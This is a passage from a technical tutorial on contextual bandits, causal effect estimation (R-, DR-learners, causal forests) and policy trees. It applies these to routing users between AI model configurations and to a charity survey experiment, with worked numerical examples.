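4. It observes the outcome $y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) and updates that configuration only, adding $xx^\top$ to $B_a$ and $yx$ to $f_a$.

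Suppose the first user is a novice who gets the supportive configuration and succeeds. Then

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \hat\theta = B^{-1} f = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 \\ 1/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The estimated success rate with the supportive style is now 2/3 for novices and 1/3 for experienced users. The estimate for experienced users rose too because the data don't yet show whether the success depended on the user being a novice. The uncertainty about novices, $x^\top B^{-1} x$, has fallen from 2 to 2/3. The direct configuration still has an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 2.

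If the next user is also a novice and $v$ is 0.5, the draws for supportive have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.41, and the draws for direct have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The supportive draw is higher 79% of the time, so this user has a 79% chance of being assigned to supportive and a 21% chance of being assigned to direct. After 200 novices in each configuration, supportive would get about 95% of new novices if the observed success rates equaled the true ones.

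Agrawal and Goyal proved that, with high probability, total regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of users. Quadrupling the number of users about doubles this bound, so the bound per user about halves. But the proof requires a lot of exploration. For an experiment with 3,000 users and four weights, $v$ has to be about 10 instead of 0.5, and the second novice would then get supportive with a probability of only 52%.

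### Upper confidence bounds

The main alternative to Thompson sampling adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the highest total. LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) introduced in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, chooses the option with the largest value of

$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top B_a^{-1} x}.$$

After the same first user, with $\alpha = 1.5$, the second novice's total is $0.67 + 1.5 \times 0.82 = 1.89$ for supportive and $0 + 1.5 \times 1.41 = 2.12$ for direct. The novice gets direct because the company knows less about that option. With $\alpha = 1$, the totals are 1.48 and 1.41, and the novice gets supportive. In both cases, one option has an assignment probability of 1 and the other has 0. LinUCB explores over time, but its assignments have no overlap at any given moment, which makes its data harder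 to reuse.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, where it got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored differences between users. They needed no new experiment because Yahoo had recorded traffic in which articles were shown at random, and such data can be used to evaluate rules devised after it was collected.

Thompson sampling often does better in practice, although upper-confidence-bound methods often have stronger theoretical guarantees, as *Estimation Considerations in Contextual Bandits* (2017) notes. In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) compared linear versions of both on language models, using three benchmarks and three levels of cost sensitivity. Thompson sampling did better in eight of the nine cases. Agrawal and Goyal also cite experiments in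 which Thompson sampling performed better when feedback was delayed, which would help the writing company if its grader needs a day to assess a draft.

### Good outcomes now or a good rule later

Once a bandit gives 95% of novices the supportive style, only about 50 of the next 1,000 novices get the direct style. This is good for the novices if the supportive style is better for them. But if the direct style did worse early on only by chance, the bandit will take a long time to correct the mistake.

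Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues proved in *Proportional Response* (2023) that the conflict is unavoidable. They measured algorithms against the best possible worst-case guarantees. On some problems with clear differences between the options, an algorithm that divides the regret of the final rule by $\sqrt{\omega}$ must multiply the regret during the experiment by about $\sqrt{\omega}$. In their own algorithm, the company sets $\omega$ between 1 and the number of options, so the factor is at most 1.4 with two options but can reach 3.2 with ten. The conflict doesn't arise in this form when the aim is to find one best option for everyone, because an algorithm can then safely drop clearly worse options. With covariates, an option that is bad for most people may still be the best for a few.

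*Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024) argues that how much to sacrifice during a trial depends on how many people will use the final rule. The writing company's 3,000-user trial with even chances has an average success rate of 0.638, compared with 0.672 for the matched rule, so the trial loses about 100 accepted drafts. If a million people use the assistant afterwards, settling on all-direct by mistake would lose 32,000. A bandit that saved all 100 drafts but raised the chance of this mistake by half a percentage point would therefore lose about 160 drafts on average, more than it saved. If the company replaces its models every few weeks, few people will use the final rule, so losses during the trial matter more.

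The company's goals may also change. *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (2024) simulated a bandit whose data was later used for a second task, with a different outcome or a wider choice of rules. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm did well on the first task, but its data never became good enough for the second, however long it ran. When the algorithm chose at random 10% of the time, the rule for the second task kept improving, but results during the experiment were worse by a constant amount.

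Random choices of this kind set a minimum for the assignment probabilities. With a 10% minimum, the writing company always gives at least one novice in ten the direct style. Once the bandit has matched the groups correctly, the company loses about 0.7 accepted drafts per 100 users to these random choices, compared with 3.4 in a trial with even chances. But it also learns more slowly. With a constant 90:10 split, it would need about 3,350 novices instead of 1,180 to detect the 8-point effect, because only one in ten would get the direct style.

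Many algorithms let the floor fall as they become more confident. Zhan, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, worked out how fast it can fall. If $g_t$ is the floor for the $t$-th user, then in the worst case the regret of any learned rule is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of the allowed rules}}{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T}}.$$

The sum of the floor over all users is the average number of users each option is guaranteed to get. For 3,000 users and two options, it is 300 with a constant floor of 10%, about 107 with a floor of $1/\sqrt{t}$, and about 8 with a floor of $1/t$. If the floor falls faster than $1/t$, the sum stops growing, and even unlimited data can't guarantee a good rule. In the charity experiment, Athey and colleagues used a slowly falling floor, after equal chances had produced better rules than standard bandits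 in simulations.

A bandit also complicates the later analysis. Simple averages tend to be too low, because an option that starts badly by chance gets few further users to correct its average, while one that starts well by chance gets many. Ordinary significance tests that ignore the bandit's changing choice probabilities are generally invalid, according to *Valid Post-Contextual Bandit Inference* (2025). The usual remedy is to weight the observations. In *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*, Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021) divide each observation by the probability of the bandit's choice at the time it was made, and they prove that models fitted to the weighted data come close to the best available as data accumulate.

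### Bandit routers for language models

A bandit router normally learns only how well the model it picked performed. The router in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) has the same limitation and must also keep users' satisfaction above a set level. Recent work tries to learn more from each query.

Sridhar and colleagues fill in some of the missing outcomes with predictions. Their router observes the true outcome, accuracy minus a cost penalty, only for the model it chooses. A second system, trained in advance on benchmark data, predicts how related models would have done on the same query. These predictions, called surrogate rewards, can be wrong, and a version that pooled them with true outcomes did worse than one that kept them separate. The better version runs an ordinary bandit alongside one that uses the predictions and gives more weight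 to whichever is doing better. It beat the strongest competing bandit by about 7.0%, 2.3% and 0.8% on three benchmarks. Their theory also assumes that every model has some minimum probability of being chosen, which a router can ensure by making some choices at random.

*Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials* (Bae, Son and Lee, 2026) uses retries instead of ratings as feedback. Its router counts an answer as a failure if the user repeats the question, and as a success otherwise. It uses Thompson sampling, plus forced exploration with a probability that falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$. It also decides which waiting query to answer next, since every retry lengthens the queue for everyone else, a clear case of interference between users.

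In a simulation on the RouterBench dataset, the queue under Bae and colleagues' method was on average 3.8 queries longer than under the best possible policy after 5,000 rounds. Under the best router trained in advance, which answered queries in order of arrival, it was 110 queries longer. Bae and colleagues' method satisfied only slightly more users, 59.5 per 100 rounds against 57.3, but about 60 new queries arrived every 100 rounds, so even a small shortfall built up into a long queue.

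This simulation generated retries from benchmark scores and costs, not from people's behavior. Bae and colleagues also used real ChatGPT conversations, but only to test the order in which their method answered queries, because no public logs exist from a service that routes between several models. In real use, the router would count a person who gives up and closes the window as satisfied. If novices give up more often than experienced users, the router would learn to serve novices badly.

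Other routers reduce the burden of learning at the start or during use. *OrcaRouter* (2026) first trains on queries that every model has answered, then freezes its routing rule or keeps learning from single outcomes. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) chooses when to request feedback, which matters if a human has to grade the answers.

The gains in these papers come mostly from benchmarks and simulations, and the routers match models to the text of queries. The gains are evidence that bandits can learn such a match quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether a survey answer would help a router choose between two styles.

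### What to log

The most important thing to record is the assignment probability at the moment of each choice. Anyone can work it out later if a trial assigns users by a fair coin, but a bandit changes it constantly, and each version of the assignment rule may serve only one user. Zhan and colleagues point out that a probability function can't be estimated from a single observation. Storing one probability per user is easy, even if storing every version of the rule is impractical.

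Thompson sampling doesn't directly produce this probability, but the company can estimate it by repeating the random draw 1,000 times for each user and counting how often each configuration wins. For the second novice in the example, about 790 of the draws would favour supportive. The company then raises any probability below the floor, lowers the others so that the total is still 1, records the final probabilities, and uses them to pick the configuration at random. Using the wrong probability in the analysis can seriously distort the results. If a novice who got direct had a 5% chance of getting it, that novice's result should count 20 times, but an analyst who assumed a 50% chance would count it only twice.

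The company also needs the covariates as they were when it made the choice, since a user may later correct a survey answer. It should record which options were available then, which version of the configuration the user received, and the outcome with its date. It should also log missing outcomes, because Frauen and colleagues warn that in many systems only some answers ever get a label.

These records need protection even if they contain no text. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) tested what the choice of model alone reveals about a conversation. When the router RouteLLM was set to send half of all queries to its stronger model, it sent requests about harassment and self-harm to that model 19 percentage points less often than comparable requests of the same length. For medical requests, the gap was 31 points. Someone who sees only which model answered each of a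 person's questions may therefore learn something about that person's health, so the company should guard the routing log as carefully as the conversations.

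## Estimating the effects and building an assignment rule

Suppose the writing company has finished a trial with 1,200 novices and 1,800 experienced users, split evenly between the two configurations. If it knows only each user's experience level, it can estimate each group's effect by subtracting the success rate under the direct style from the rate under the supportive style. It needs more complex methods when it knows so much about each user that hardly any two are alike, or when the assignment probabilities varied, as they do in a bandit or in logs.

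The methods below all assume overlap and no unmeasured confounding, which a randomised trial guarantees. Let $A$ be 1 if a user got the supportive style and 0 if they got the direct one, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that a user with covariates $x$ got the supportive style. Let $\mu_1(x)$ be the average outcome for users with covariates $x$ if all of them got the supportive style, and $\mu_0(x)$ the average if all of them got the direct one. The CATE is then $\tau(x) = \mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x)$.

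### Two separate models: the T-learner

The T-learner (T for "two") follows this formula literally. The company trains one model to predict outcomes among users who got the supportive style and another among users who got the direct style. It then asks both models about a new user and subtracts:

$$\hat\tau(x) = \hat\mu_1(x) - \hat\mu_0(x).$$

Any prediction software can fit these models, and a third configuration only requires a third model. The weakness is that the models are fitted to predict outcomes rather than the difference between styles. Suppose that users who outline their drafts first are 10 points more likely to succeed with either style, and that 2,700 users got the direct style but only 300 got the supportive one. The direct model will learn that outlining helps, but the supportive model may miss this pattern because it is fitted to so few users. If it does, subtracting the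 predictions makes the supportive style look 10 points worse for people who outline than for everyone else, although outlining doesn't change the effect of the style.

*Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Nie and Wager, 2017) describes this problem for the lasso, a type of regression that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero. Shrinking two models separately can push the difference between them away from zero. *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) simulates an extreme case in which outcomes followed the same jagged curve with and without treatment, so the true effect was zero everywhere. People on one half of the curve had a 10% chance of treatment, and people on the other half had a 90% chance. The models for treated and untreated people made errors in different places, and subtracting one from the other produced a bumpy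 effect curve that an analyst could easily mistake for real subgroups.

The T-learner works well when the options have little in common. Nie and Wager compared several methods in four artificial settings with 500 or 1,000 data points each. The T-learner did well when outcomes under one treatment carried no information about outcomes under the other. Their own method was clearly better in the two settings with strong confounding and a simple effect, and all the methods did reasonably well in a randomised trial. Two prompts for the same model probably have a lot in common, since a user who struggles with one is likely to struggle with the other. The T-learner is therefore a better fit for comparing very different models.

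### Regression on residuals: the R-learner

Nie and Wager's method, the R-learner, estimates the effect directly. It uses an equation that the economist Peter Robinson used in 1988:

$$Y - \mu(x) = (A - e(x))\,\tau(x) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the average outcome of users with covariates $x$, whichever style they got. For novices with even chances it is 0.59, halfway between 0.55 and 0.63. Those who got the supportive style do $0.5 \times 0.08 = 0.04$ better than this on average, and those who got the direct style do 0.04 worse. The method has three steps:

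1. Predict each user's outcome and assignment probability from the covariates, using models trained without that user's data.
2. Subtract these predictions from what actually happened, which leaves an outcome residual and an assignment residual.
3. Find the effect function that best explains the first residual by the second, by minimising
$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i)\big) - \big(A_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)\,\tau(X_i)\Big]^2$$
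plus a penalty for complicated effect functions.

A novice who succeeds with the supportive style has an outcome residual of 0.41 and an assignment residual of 0.5, which implies an effect of $0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82$. A novice who fails with it implies an effect of −1.18. With the direct style, success implies −0.82 and failure implies 1.18. Over many novices these figures average 0.08, the true effect, though none is believable on its own. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) shows that minimising the formula is the same as fitting a regression to these implied effects with weights of $(A - e(x))^2$.

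The first step removes patterns like the outlining one, because a single model of $\mu(x)$ learns them from all the users. The third step can then use a much simpler model than the first. Nie and Wager tested this on data from a study of phone calls urging Americans to vote. The calls had no detectable effect, so Nie and Wager added an artificial one that varied with age and voting history, and therefore knew the true effect. For the first step, they used boosting, a flexible method that adds up many small decision trees.

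| Method | Typical error in the estimated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| R-learner: boosting, then lasso for the effect | 2.2 |
| One lasso for everything | 2.5 |
| R-learner: boosting, then boosting for the effect | 3.5 |
| Flexible Bayesian trees for everything | 6.4 |

The true effects had a standard deviation of about 13 points and the training set contained 100,000 people, but a flexible model of the effect still did worse than a simple one. Nie and Wager expected boosting to perform best with a larger sample. A company with 3,000 users should therefore start with a very simple model of the effect, even if its model of the outcome is sophisticated.

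According to the theory behind the R-learner, its final estimate can be about as accurate, for one family of regression methods, as if the company had known $\mu(x)$ and $e(x)$ exactly. The first-step errors must more than halve whenever the data grow sixteenfold, which is a fairly modest requirement. The method does badly when the first step is poor, for example because the logs omit information the old router used.

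It also gives more weight to users whose assignment was uncertain. A group with even chances counts about five times as much per user as a group with a 5% chance of the supportive style, because the average weight is $e(x)(1 - e(x))$. This weighting is sensible if the model of the effect is right, but if the model is too simple, the estimate will mostly fit the groups with even chances and may be wrong for the others.

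### The doubly robust score

The DR-learner assigns each user a score for each option, including the option the user didn't get. The score is a prediction plus a correction:

$$\hat\Gamma_i(a) = \hat\mu_a(X_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}[A_i = a]}{\hat e_a(X_i)}\,\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_a(X_i)\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[A_i = a]$ is 1 if user $i$ got option $a$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat e_a$ is the estimated probability of getting it. Suppose a novice had a 50% chance of the supportive style, got it and succeeded. The prediction was 0.63, so the supportive score is

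$$0.63 + \frac{1}{0.5}(1 - 0.63) = 1.37.$$

A novice who failed with the supportive style would score −0.63. A novice who got the direct style has no supportive outcome to correct the prediction with, so their supportive score is just the prediction, 0.63. A score of 1.37 can't be one person's success rate, but the scores average out to the right rate over a group.

The score is "doubly robust" because its average is correct if either the prediction or the assumed probability is correct. If the model wrongly predicts 0.80 for novices, those who get the supportive style fall short of the prediction by 0.17 on average. Half of the novices get it and their shortfall counts double, so the average score is $0.80 - 0.17 = 0.63$, which is correct. If the prediction is right but the probability is wrong, the corrections average zero. If both are wrong, the two errors multiply. With a prediction of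 0.80 and an assumed probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the average score is 0.59, an error of about 0.04 compared with 0.17 for the prediction alone.

The weakness of the score is its denominator. If the novice who succeeded had only a 5% chance of the supportive style, the correction counts 20 times instead of twice, and the score is

$$0.63 + \frac{1}{0.05}(1 - 0.63) = 8.03.$$

If this novice had failed, the score would have been −11.97. The average over all novices is still 0.63, but now it depends on whether a handful of people succeeded. With 1,200 novices, the standard error of the estimated effect rises from 2.8 points under even chances to 6.4 points, nearly as large as the 8-point effect. The company would need about 6,100 novices to restore the original precision.

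Analysts often raise very small estimated probabilities to a minimum value, or floor. Nie and Wager used a floor of 5% for a competing method that was unstable without one. A floor limits how much any one user can affect the estimate, but it biases the estimate if the true probability is below the floor. It is safer to set a minimum assignment probability when collecting the data.

### From scores to effects: the DR-learner

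Subtracting a user's direct score from the same user's supportive score gives a noisy measure of the effect on that user. The DR-learner fits a regression to these differences. In Kennedy's version, the company does the following:

1. It divides its users at random into three parts.
2. It estimates the assignment probabilities from the first part and the two outcome models from the second.
3. It computes the score differences for the third part and fits a regression of them on the covariates.
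4. It rotates the parts, repeats the process and averages the three results.

The separation ensures that the data used to correct a model's errors aren't the data that caused them. The last regression doesn't have to use every covariate. For instance, the company could use age to improve its predictions but estimate only how the effect varies with experience.

Kennedy compared the error of this method with that of an imaginary analyst who could see both potential outcomes, and proved a limit on how much larger it can be. The difference is at most a term proportional to the error of the estimated probabilities times the error of the outcome models. In a trial or a well-logged bandit, the company knows the probabilities, so this term is zero. The proof requires the estimated probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1.

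In the simulation with the jagged curve, the doubly robust method had about one hundredth of the T-learner's squared bias. A simpler method that only weighted outcomes by the assignment probabilities had about one tenth of the T-learner's squared bias, and nearly 20 times the variance of the doubly robust method.

The R-learner and DR-learner always agree when the chances are even and they use the same predictions. For example, for the novice who succeeded with the supportive style under even chances, the DR-learner's score difference is $1.37 - 0.55 = 0.82$, the same as the effect implied by the R-learner. The methods differ when the chances vary between groups. The DR-learner weights every user equally, which adds noise, while the R-learner gives less weight to groups in which one option was rare. Neither method can make up for a lack of data on an option that a group hardly ever got.

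### Causal forests

The R-learner and DR-learner require the company to choose a model for the effect, while a causal forest finds the subgroups automatically. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) adapted the causal forest from the random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

Each causal tree divides users by a series of questions until it reaches small groups, or leaves. The estimated effect in a leaf is the average outcome of its users who got the supportive style minus that of its users who got the direct one. To choose a question, the tree looks for the two groups whose effects differ most. A common criterion is

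$$\text{(share in group 1)} \times \text{(share in group 2)} \times \text{(difference in effects)}^2.$$

Splitting users by experience gives a score of $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.14^2 = 0.0047$. If half of the users write on a phone and the effects for the two halves differ by 2 points, splitting by device gives a score of only $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.02^2 = 0.0001$, so the tree splits on experience first.

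The tree may split on a question because of noise. Suppose the company asked its 3,000 users 20 irrelevant yes-or-no questions, each dividing them in half. By chance alone, the question with the largest difference in effects between its two halves would typically show a difference of about 8 points. If the company then used the same users to estimate the effects in the leaves, the estimates would include that difference even though it was only noise.

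Wager and Athey's solution is honesty: a tree may use a user's outcome either to choose the questions or to estimate the effects, but not both. An honest forest repeats these steps, often thousands of times:

1. Draw a random subset of users and divide it in half.
2. Choose the tree's questions using the outcomes of one half.
3. Sort the other half into the leaves and estimate each leaf's effect from them.

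The forest then averages the estimates. Each tree divides its users again, so every user helps to choose questions in some trees and to estimate effects in others. In the example with 20 useless questions, the second half of the users would show no difference on average. Wager and Athey proved that, with enough data, estimates from an honest forest follow a bell curve around the true effect, so the company can compute confidence intervals for them. The proof assumes overlap and average outcomes that change smoothly with the covariates.

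Confounding can mislead a plain causal forest, because a leaf may mix users who had different assignment probabilities. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, fixed this with Robinson's equation, which the R-learner also uses. They subtract the predicted outcome and the predicted assignment from each user's data before they grow the forest. They also use the trees differently. For a new user with covariates $x$, the forest gives each past user a weight $\alpha_i(x)$ according to how often the two land in the same leaf, and it estimates the effect from one weighted regression:

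$$\hat\tau(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,(A_i - \bar A)(Y_i - \bar Y)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,(A_i - \bar A)^2}.$$

$\bar A$ and $\bar Y$ are averages with the same weights. In their simulations with both confounding and varying effects, subtracting the predictions first cut the squared error by more than half. Without confounding, it made almost no difference.

Honesty can make forests less accurate, because each tree has only half of its data for each job. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, compared honest and ordinary forests on 7,500 benchmark datasets. When effects varied a lot and there was enough data to detect the variation, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of ordinary ones. When the variation was small or hard to detect, honesty worked reasonably well. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023)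 left honesty out of its main simulations because it needs large samples.

Hou and Fernández-Loría explain the result with a tree that can split only once when only one of many covariates matters. An ordinary tree finds the right covariate more often but exaggerates the effect. If the average effect is near zero, as in the writing example, exaggeration doesn't change which style looks better in each group, so an ordinary forest may well produce the better rule. But its estimates would overstate the gain, so the company would have to measure the gain on other users.

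Nie and Wager tested causal forests and Bayesian trees on a simulated randomised trial of 10,000 people. Causal forests did better when the effect jumped at a cutoff, and Bayesian trees did slightly better when it changed smoothly. When outcomes were very noisy, neither method did much better than assuming the same effect for everyone.

### Following the sign or searching for a rule

The simplest rule gives the supportive style to everyone whose estimated CATE is positive and the direct style to everyone else. If the estimates were perfect, no rule could do better. With real data, errors in the estimates affect who gets which style, and the rule is hard to interpret if the estimates come from a forest of 2,000 trees.

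The alternative is to decide in advance what kinds of rule are acceptable and search among them for the one with the highest estimated value. Kitagawa and Tetenov introduced this approach in 2018 as empirical welfare maximisation, which *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) describes as maximising the sample version of average welfare. If $\Pi$ is the set of acceptable rules, the company chooses

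$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat\Gamma_i(\pi(X_i)).$$

For each candidate rule, the formula adds up the scores of the options that rule would have given each user, then selects the rule with the highest total. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Athey and Wager, 2017) proposed using doubly robust scores for this and extended the approach to data with unknown assignment probabilities. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) explains that Athey and Wager's guarantee on regret requires accurate models of outcomes and assignment, and a limit on how complex the rules can be.

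Searching for a rule can give a different answer from estimating the effects as accurately as possible. Suppose the company's rule can have only one cutoff, based on how many long pieces a user finished last year. It has three groups of equal size:

| Long pieces finished | Effect of the supportive style |
|---|---|
| None | +0.30 |
| 1 to 5 | +0.04 |
| More than 5 | −0.06 |

A tree that maximizes the difference in effects puts the cutoff after the first group. The effects in the other two groups average −0.01, so both get the direct style, and the rule gains $0.30/3 = 0.100$ over giving everyone the direct style. A search for the best rule puts the cutoff after the second group, where the better option changes, and gains $(0.30 + 0.04)/3 = 0.113$. Combining the first two groups doesn't hurt this rule, even though their effects are 0.30 and 0.04, because both should get the same style.

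### Choosing a shallow tree by hand

A policy tree is a rule structured as a decision tree, with an option in each leaf instead of an estimated effect. Athey and colleagues use trees to choose charities for people in the experiment described in the next section. For a small tree, the search is simple enough to do by hand.

The table shows ten users from the writing company's trial, each of whom had a 50% chance of being assigned either style. The company also asked each user whether their draft was due that day. The predicted success rates come from other users' data and are the same as in the original example: 0.55 and 0.63 for novices, and 0.70 and 0.64 for experienced users.

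| User | Experience | Due today? | Style received | Draft accepted? | Direct score | Supportive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novice | No | Supportive | Yes | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| 2 | Novice | No | Supportive | Yes | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| 3 | Novice | No | Direct | No | −0.55 | 0.63 |
| 4 | Novice | Yes | Supportive | No | 0.55 | −0.63 |
| 5 | Experienced | No | Supportive | No | 0.70 | −0.64 |
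| 6 | Experienced | No | Direct | Yes | 1.30 | 0.64 |
| 7 | Experienced | No | Direct | Yes | 1.30 | 0.64 |
| 8 | Experienced | Yes | Supportive | Yes | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| 9 | Experienced | Yes | Direct | Yes | 1.30 | 0.64 |
| 10 | Experienced | Yes | Direct | Yes | 1.30 | 0.64 |

The company starts with rules that assign everyone the same option without asking any questions. The direct scores add up to 7.70 and the supportive scores to 6.02, so direct is the best single option, with an estimated value of 0.770.

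Next it tries each question. For novices, the direct scores add up to 1.10 and the supportive scores to 2.74, so novices get the supportive style. For experienced users, the totals are 6.60 and 3.28, so experienced users get the direct style. This rule's total is $2.74 + 6.60 = 9.34$, a value of 0.934. For users without a deadline, the totals are 3.85 for direct and 4.01 for supportive, and for users with one, they are 3.85 and 2.01. The best rule based on deadlines therefore has a total of $4.01 + 3.85 = 7.86$, a value of 0.786. If the tree can include only one question, the company should choose the one about experience.

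A tree with two questions can score even higher on these ten people. It gives the supportive style to novices without a deadline and the direct style to everyone else, for a total of 10.52 and a value of 1.052, which is an impossible success rate of over 100%. All of the improvement over the experience rule comes from user 4, the only novice with a deadline, whose draft happened to fail with the supportive style. With thousands of users the estimate would be less implausible, but a deep enough tree would always reach groups this small.

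### What a simple class of rules buys and costs

A simple class of rules limits overfitting because it contains fewer rules that might happen to fit the noise. With five yes-or-no questions, 12 rules use at most one question: two that ignore the answers and two for each question. Trees with up to two questions on any path allow at most 500 rules. If the company may choose freely for each of the 32 possible sets of answers, there are $2^{32}$ rules, or more than four billion. Standard regret bounds for a finite set of $N$ rules and $n$ users grow with $\sqrt{\log(N)/n}$. By that measure, the company needs about nine times as many users to get the same guarantee with free choice as with the rules that use at most one question.

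A small decision tree is also easy to inspect. A manager who sees the rule "novices get the supportive style" can ask whether it makes sense, explain it to users and notice if it relies on something it shouldn't.

However, the best simple rule may be worse than the best rule overall. Suppose the supportive style raises success by 20 points for novices who write fiction but lowers it by 4 points for those who write reports, and the two groups are equal in size. The average effect for novices is 8 points, so the experience rule gains 0.032 over all-direct. A tree that also split on genre would gain $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.040$. The simple rule gains 0.008 less and, more importantly, makes the half of novices who write reports slightly worse off.

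Questions like these work better for surveys than for query text, which has no obvious list of yes-or-no properties. Tsiourvas and colleagues therefore searched among neural networks when they trained their router. A network gives each model a share of each query. Training gradually adjusts the network to increase the sum of the doubly robust scores weighted by those shares, which shifts the shares towards the models with the best scores. This is the same kind of search over a far more flexible class of rules, so it needs much more data and the resulting rule is harder to interpret.

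### Adding costs

So far the rule has treated both options as free. Zhang and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, send a query $q$ to the premium model only if its expected gain in quality, $m(q)$, exceeds a threshold $w$. This assumes that the premium model costs one unit more for every query. If the difference in cost varies, the condition becomes

$$m(q) > w \times \big(\text{cost of premium model} - \text{cost of cheap model}\big),$$

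where $w$ is the gain in quality that justifies one unit of extra cost. In practice, providers charge for the length of the question and the answer, so the company also has to predict how long each model's answer will be.

The company's gain from such a threshold depends on the large model's price. In the routing example from the previous section, the large model was right 4 percentage points more often on easy queries and 20 points more often on hard ones. The table shows the share of correct answers minus the cost at several prices, for an equal mix of easy and hard queries.

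| Price $w$ | Large model for all | Small model for all | Threshold rule | Gain over best single option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.750 | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.005 |
| 0.12 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.690 | 0.040 |
| 0.18 | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.660 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.520 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0 |

At prices below 0.04, every query should go to the large model, and at prices above 0.20, none should. Routing helps most at 0.12, where sending every query to the large model is as good as sending none. A company that reports a large gain from routing should therefore state the price it assumed, since the gain might disappear at a different price.

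Users may also differ in how much they mind the cost. Tsiourvas and colleagues show that as the price rises, the best model for a given query changes only at certain points. They train separate routers for a few prices and use a small network to interpolate for the rest. With a policy tree, the company can subtract the price from every score for the more expensive option before it searches. In the table of ten users, the supportive style has an average advantage of 0.41 among novices, so the experience rule would still hold for any extra cost below that.

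### Leaving uncertain users on the best single option

The company may also want to depart from the best single option only when the evidence is strong. One way to do this is to require the whole 95% confidence interval for the gain to lie above zero, or above the price if there is one. In the trial with 1,200 novices, an estimated effect of 0.08 has an interval from about 0.02 to 0.14, so novices get the supportive style. If the trial had included only 300 novices, the same estimate would have an interval from about −0.03 to 0.19, and novices would stay on the direct style.

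This caution matters most when there are many small groups. Suppose the direct style is really 4 points better for everyone, and the company divides 3,000 users into 32 equal groups. Each estimated effect has a standard error of about 10 points. If the company follows the sign of each estimate, it will give the supportive style to about 34% of users by mistake, which lowers the overall success rate by 1.4 points. If it requires the interval to lie above zero, it will make this mistake for only about 1% of users.

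But caution can also waste a real benefit. If the effect on the 300 novices really is 0.08, leaving novices on the direct style gives up the entire gain of 0.032 from matching. How strict the rule should be depends on what the company believes about effects in general and on how harmful each kind of mistake is. As a compromise, the company can move each group's estimate towards the overall average, moving it further for smaller groups, and then use the sign of the adjusted estimate to choose the group's style. With any rule, the company still has to test on other users whether the differences it relies on are real.

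## A complete experiment: choosing charities from survey answers

The charity experiment by Athey and colleagues is the clearest complete example of matching people to options by their survey answers, though it doesn't involve AI. In an online survey, Athey and colleagues asked each person 18 questions, showed them one charity, and asked how they would feel about a donation to it. They used the results to learn a rule for choosing charities, then tested the rule on new people.

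### The survey

Eight of the questions covered age, gender, race, marital status, religiousness, place of residence, most recent donation and political party. Another four asked how strongly people agreed with statements about immigration, global warming, gun rights and abortion. The last six asked how often they used social media and five news outlets. People answered all 18 questions before seeing a charity.

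Each person then saw the logo and a short description of one of eight organisations: Greenpeace, Planned Parenthood, Black Lives Matter (BLM), the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), the Clinton Foundation or the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The outcome was their rating of how "people like you" would feel if the researchers donated 1,000 USD to that organisation, from −10 (extremely dissatisfied) to 10 (extremely satisfied). This rating is a proxy for generosity, since nobody had to give their own money.

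Athey and colleagues dropped anyone who couldn't remember which charity they had just seen. This is a sensible attention check, but because it comes after assignment, it could slightly distort the comparison. If people who don't care about a charity are also more likely to forget it, its average rating will be based on people with stronger feelings.

### Two pilots and a charity that suited everyone

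The first pilot, in March 2020, randomly assigned 2,463 people to nine charities. Athey and colleagues learned rules from half of the data and tested them on the other half. Greenpeace was the best single charity, with an average rating of 5.2. A policy tree with one question scored 1.7 points higher, while trees with up to two or three questions per person gained only about 1.1. The deeper trees could have represented the same rule as the simpler one, so they had probably fitted some noise.

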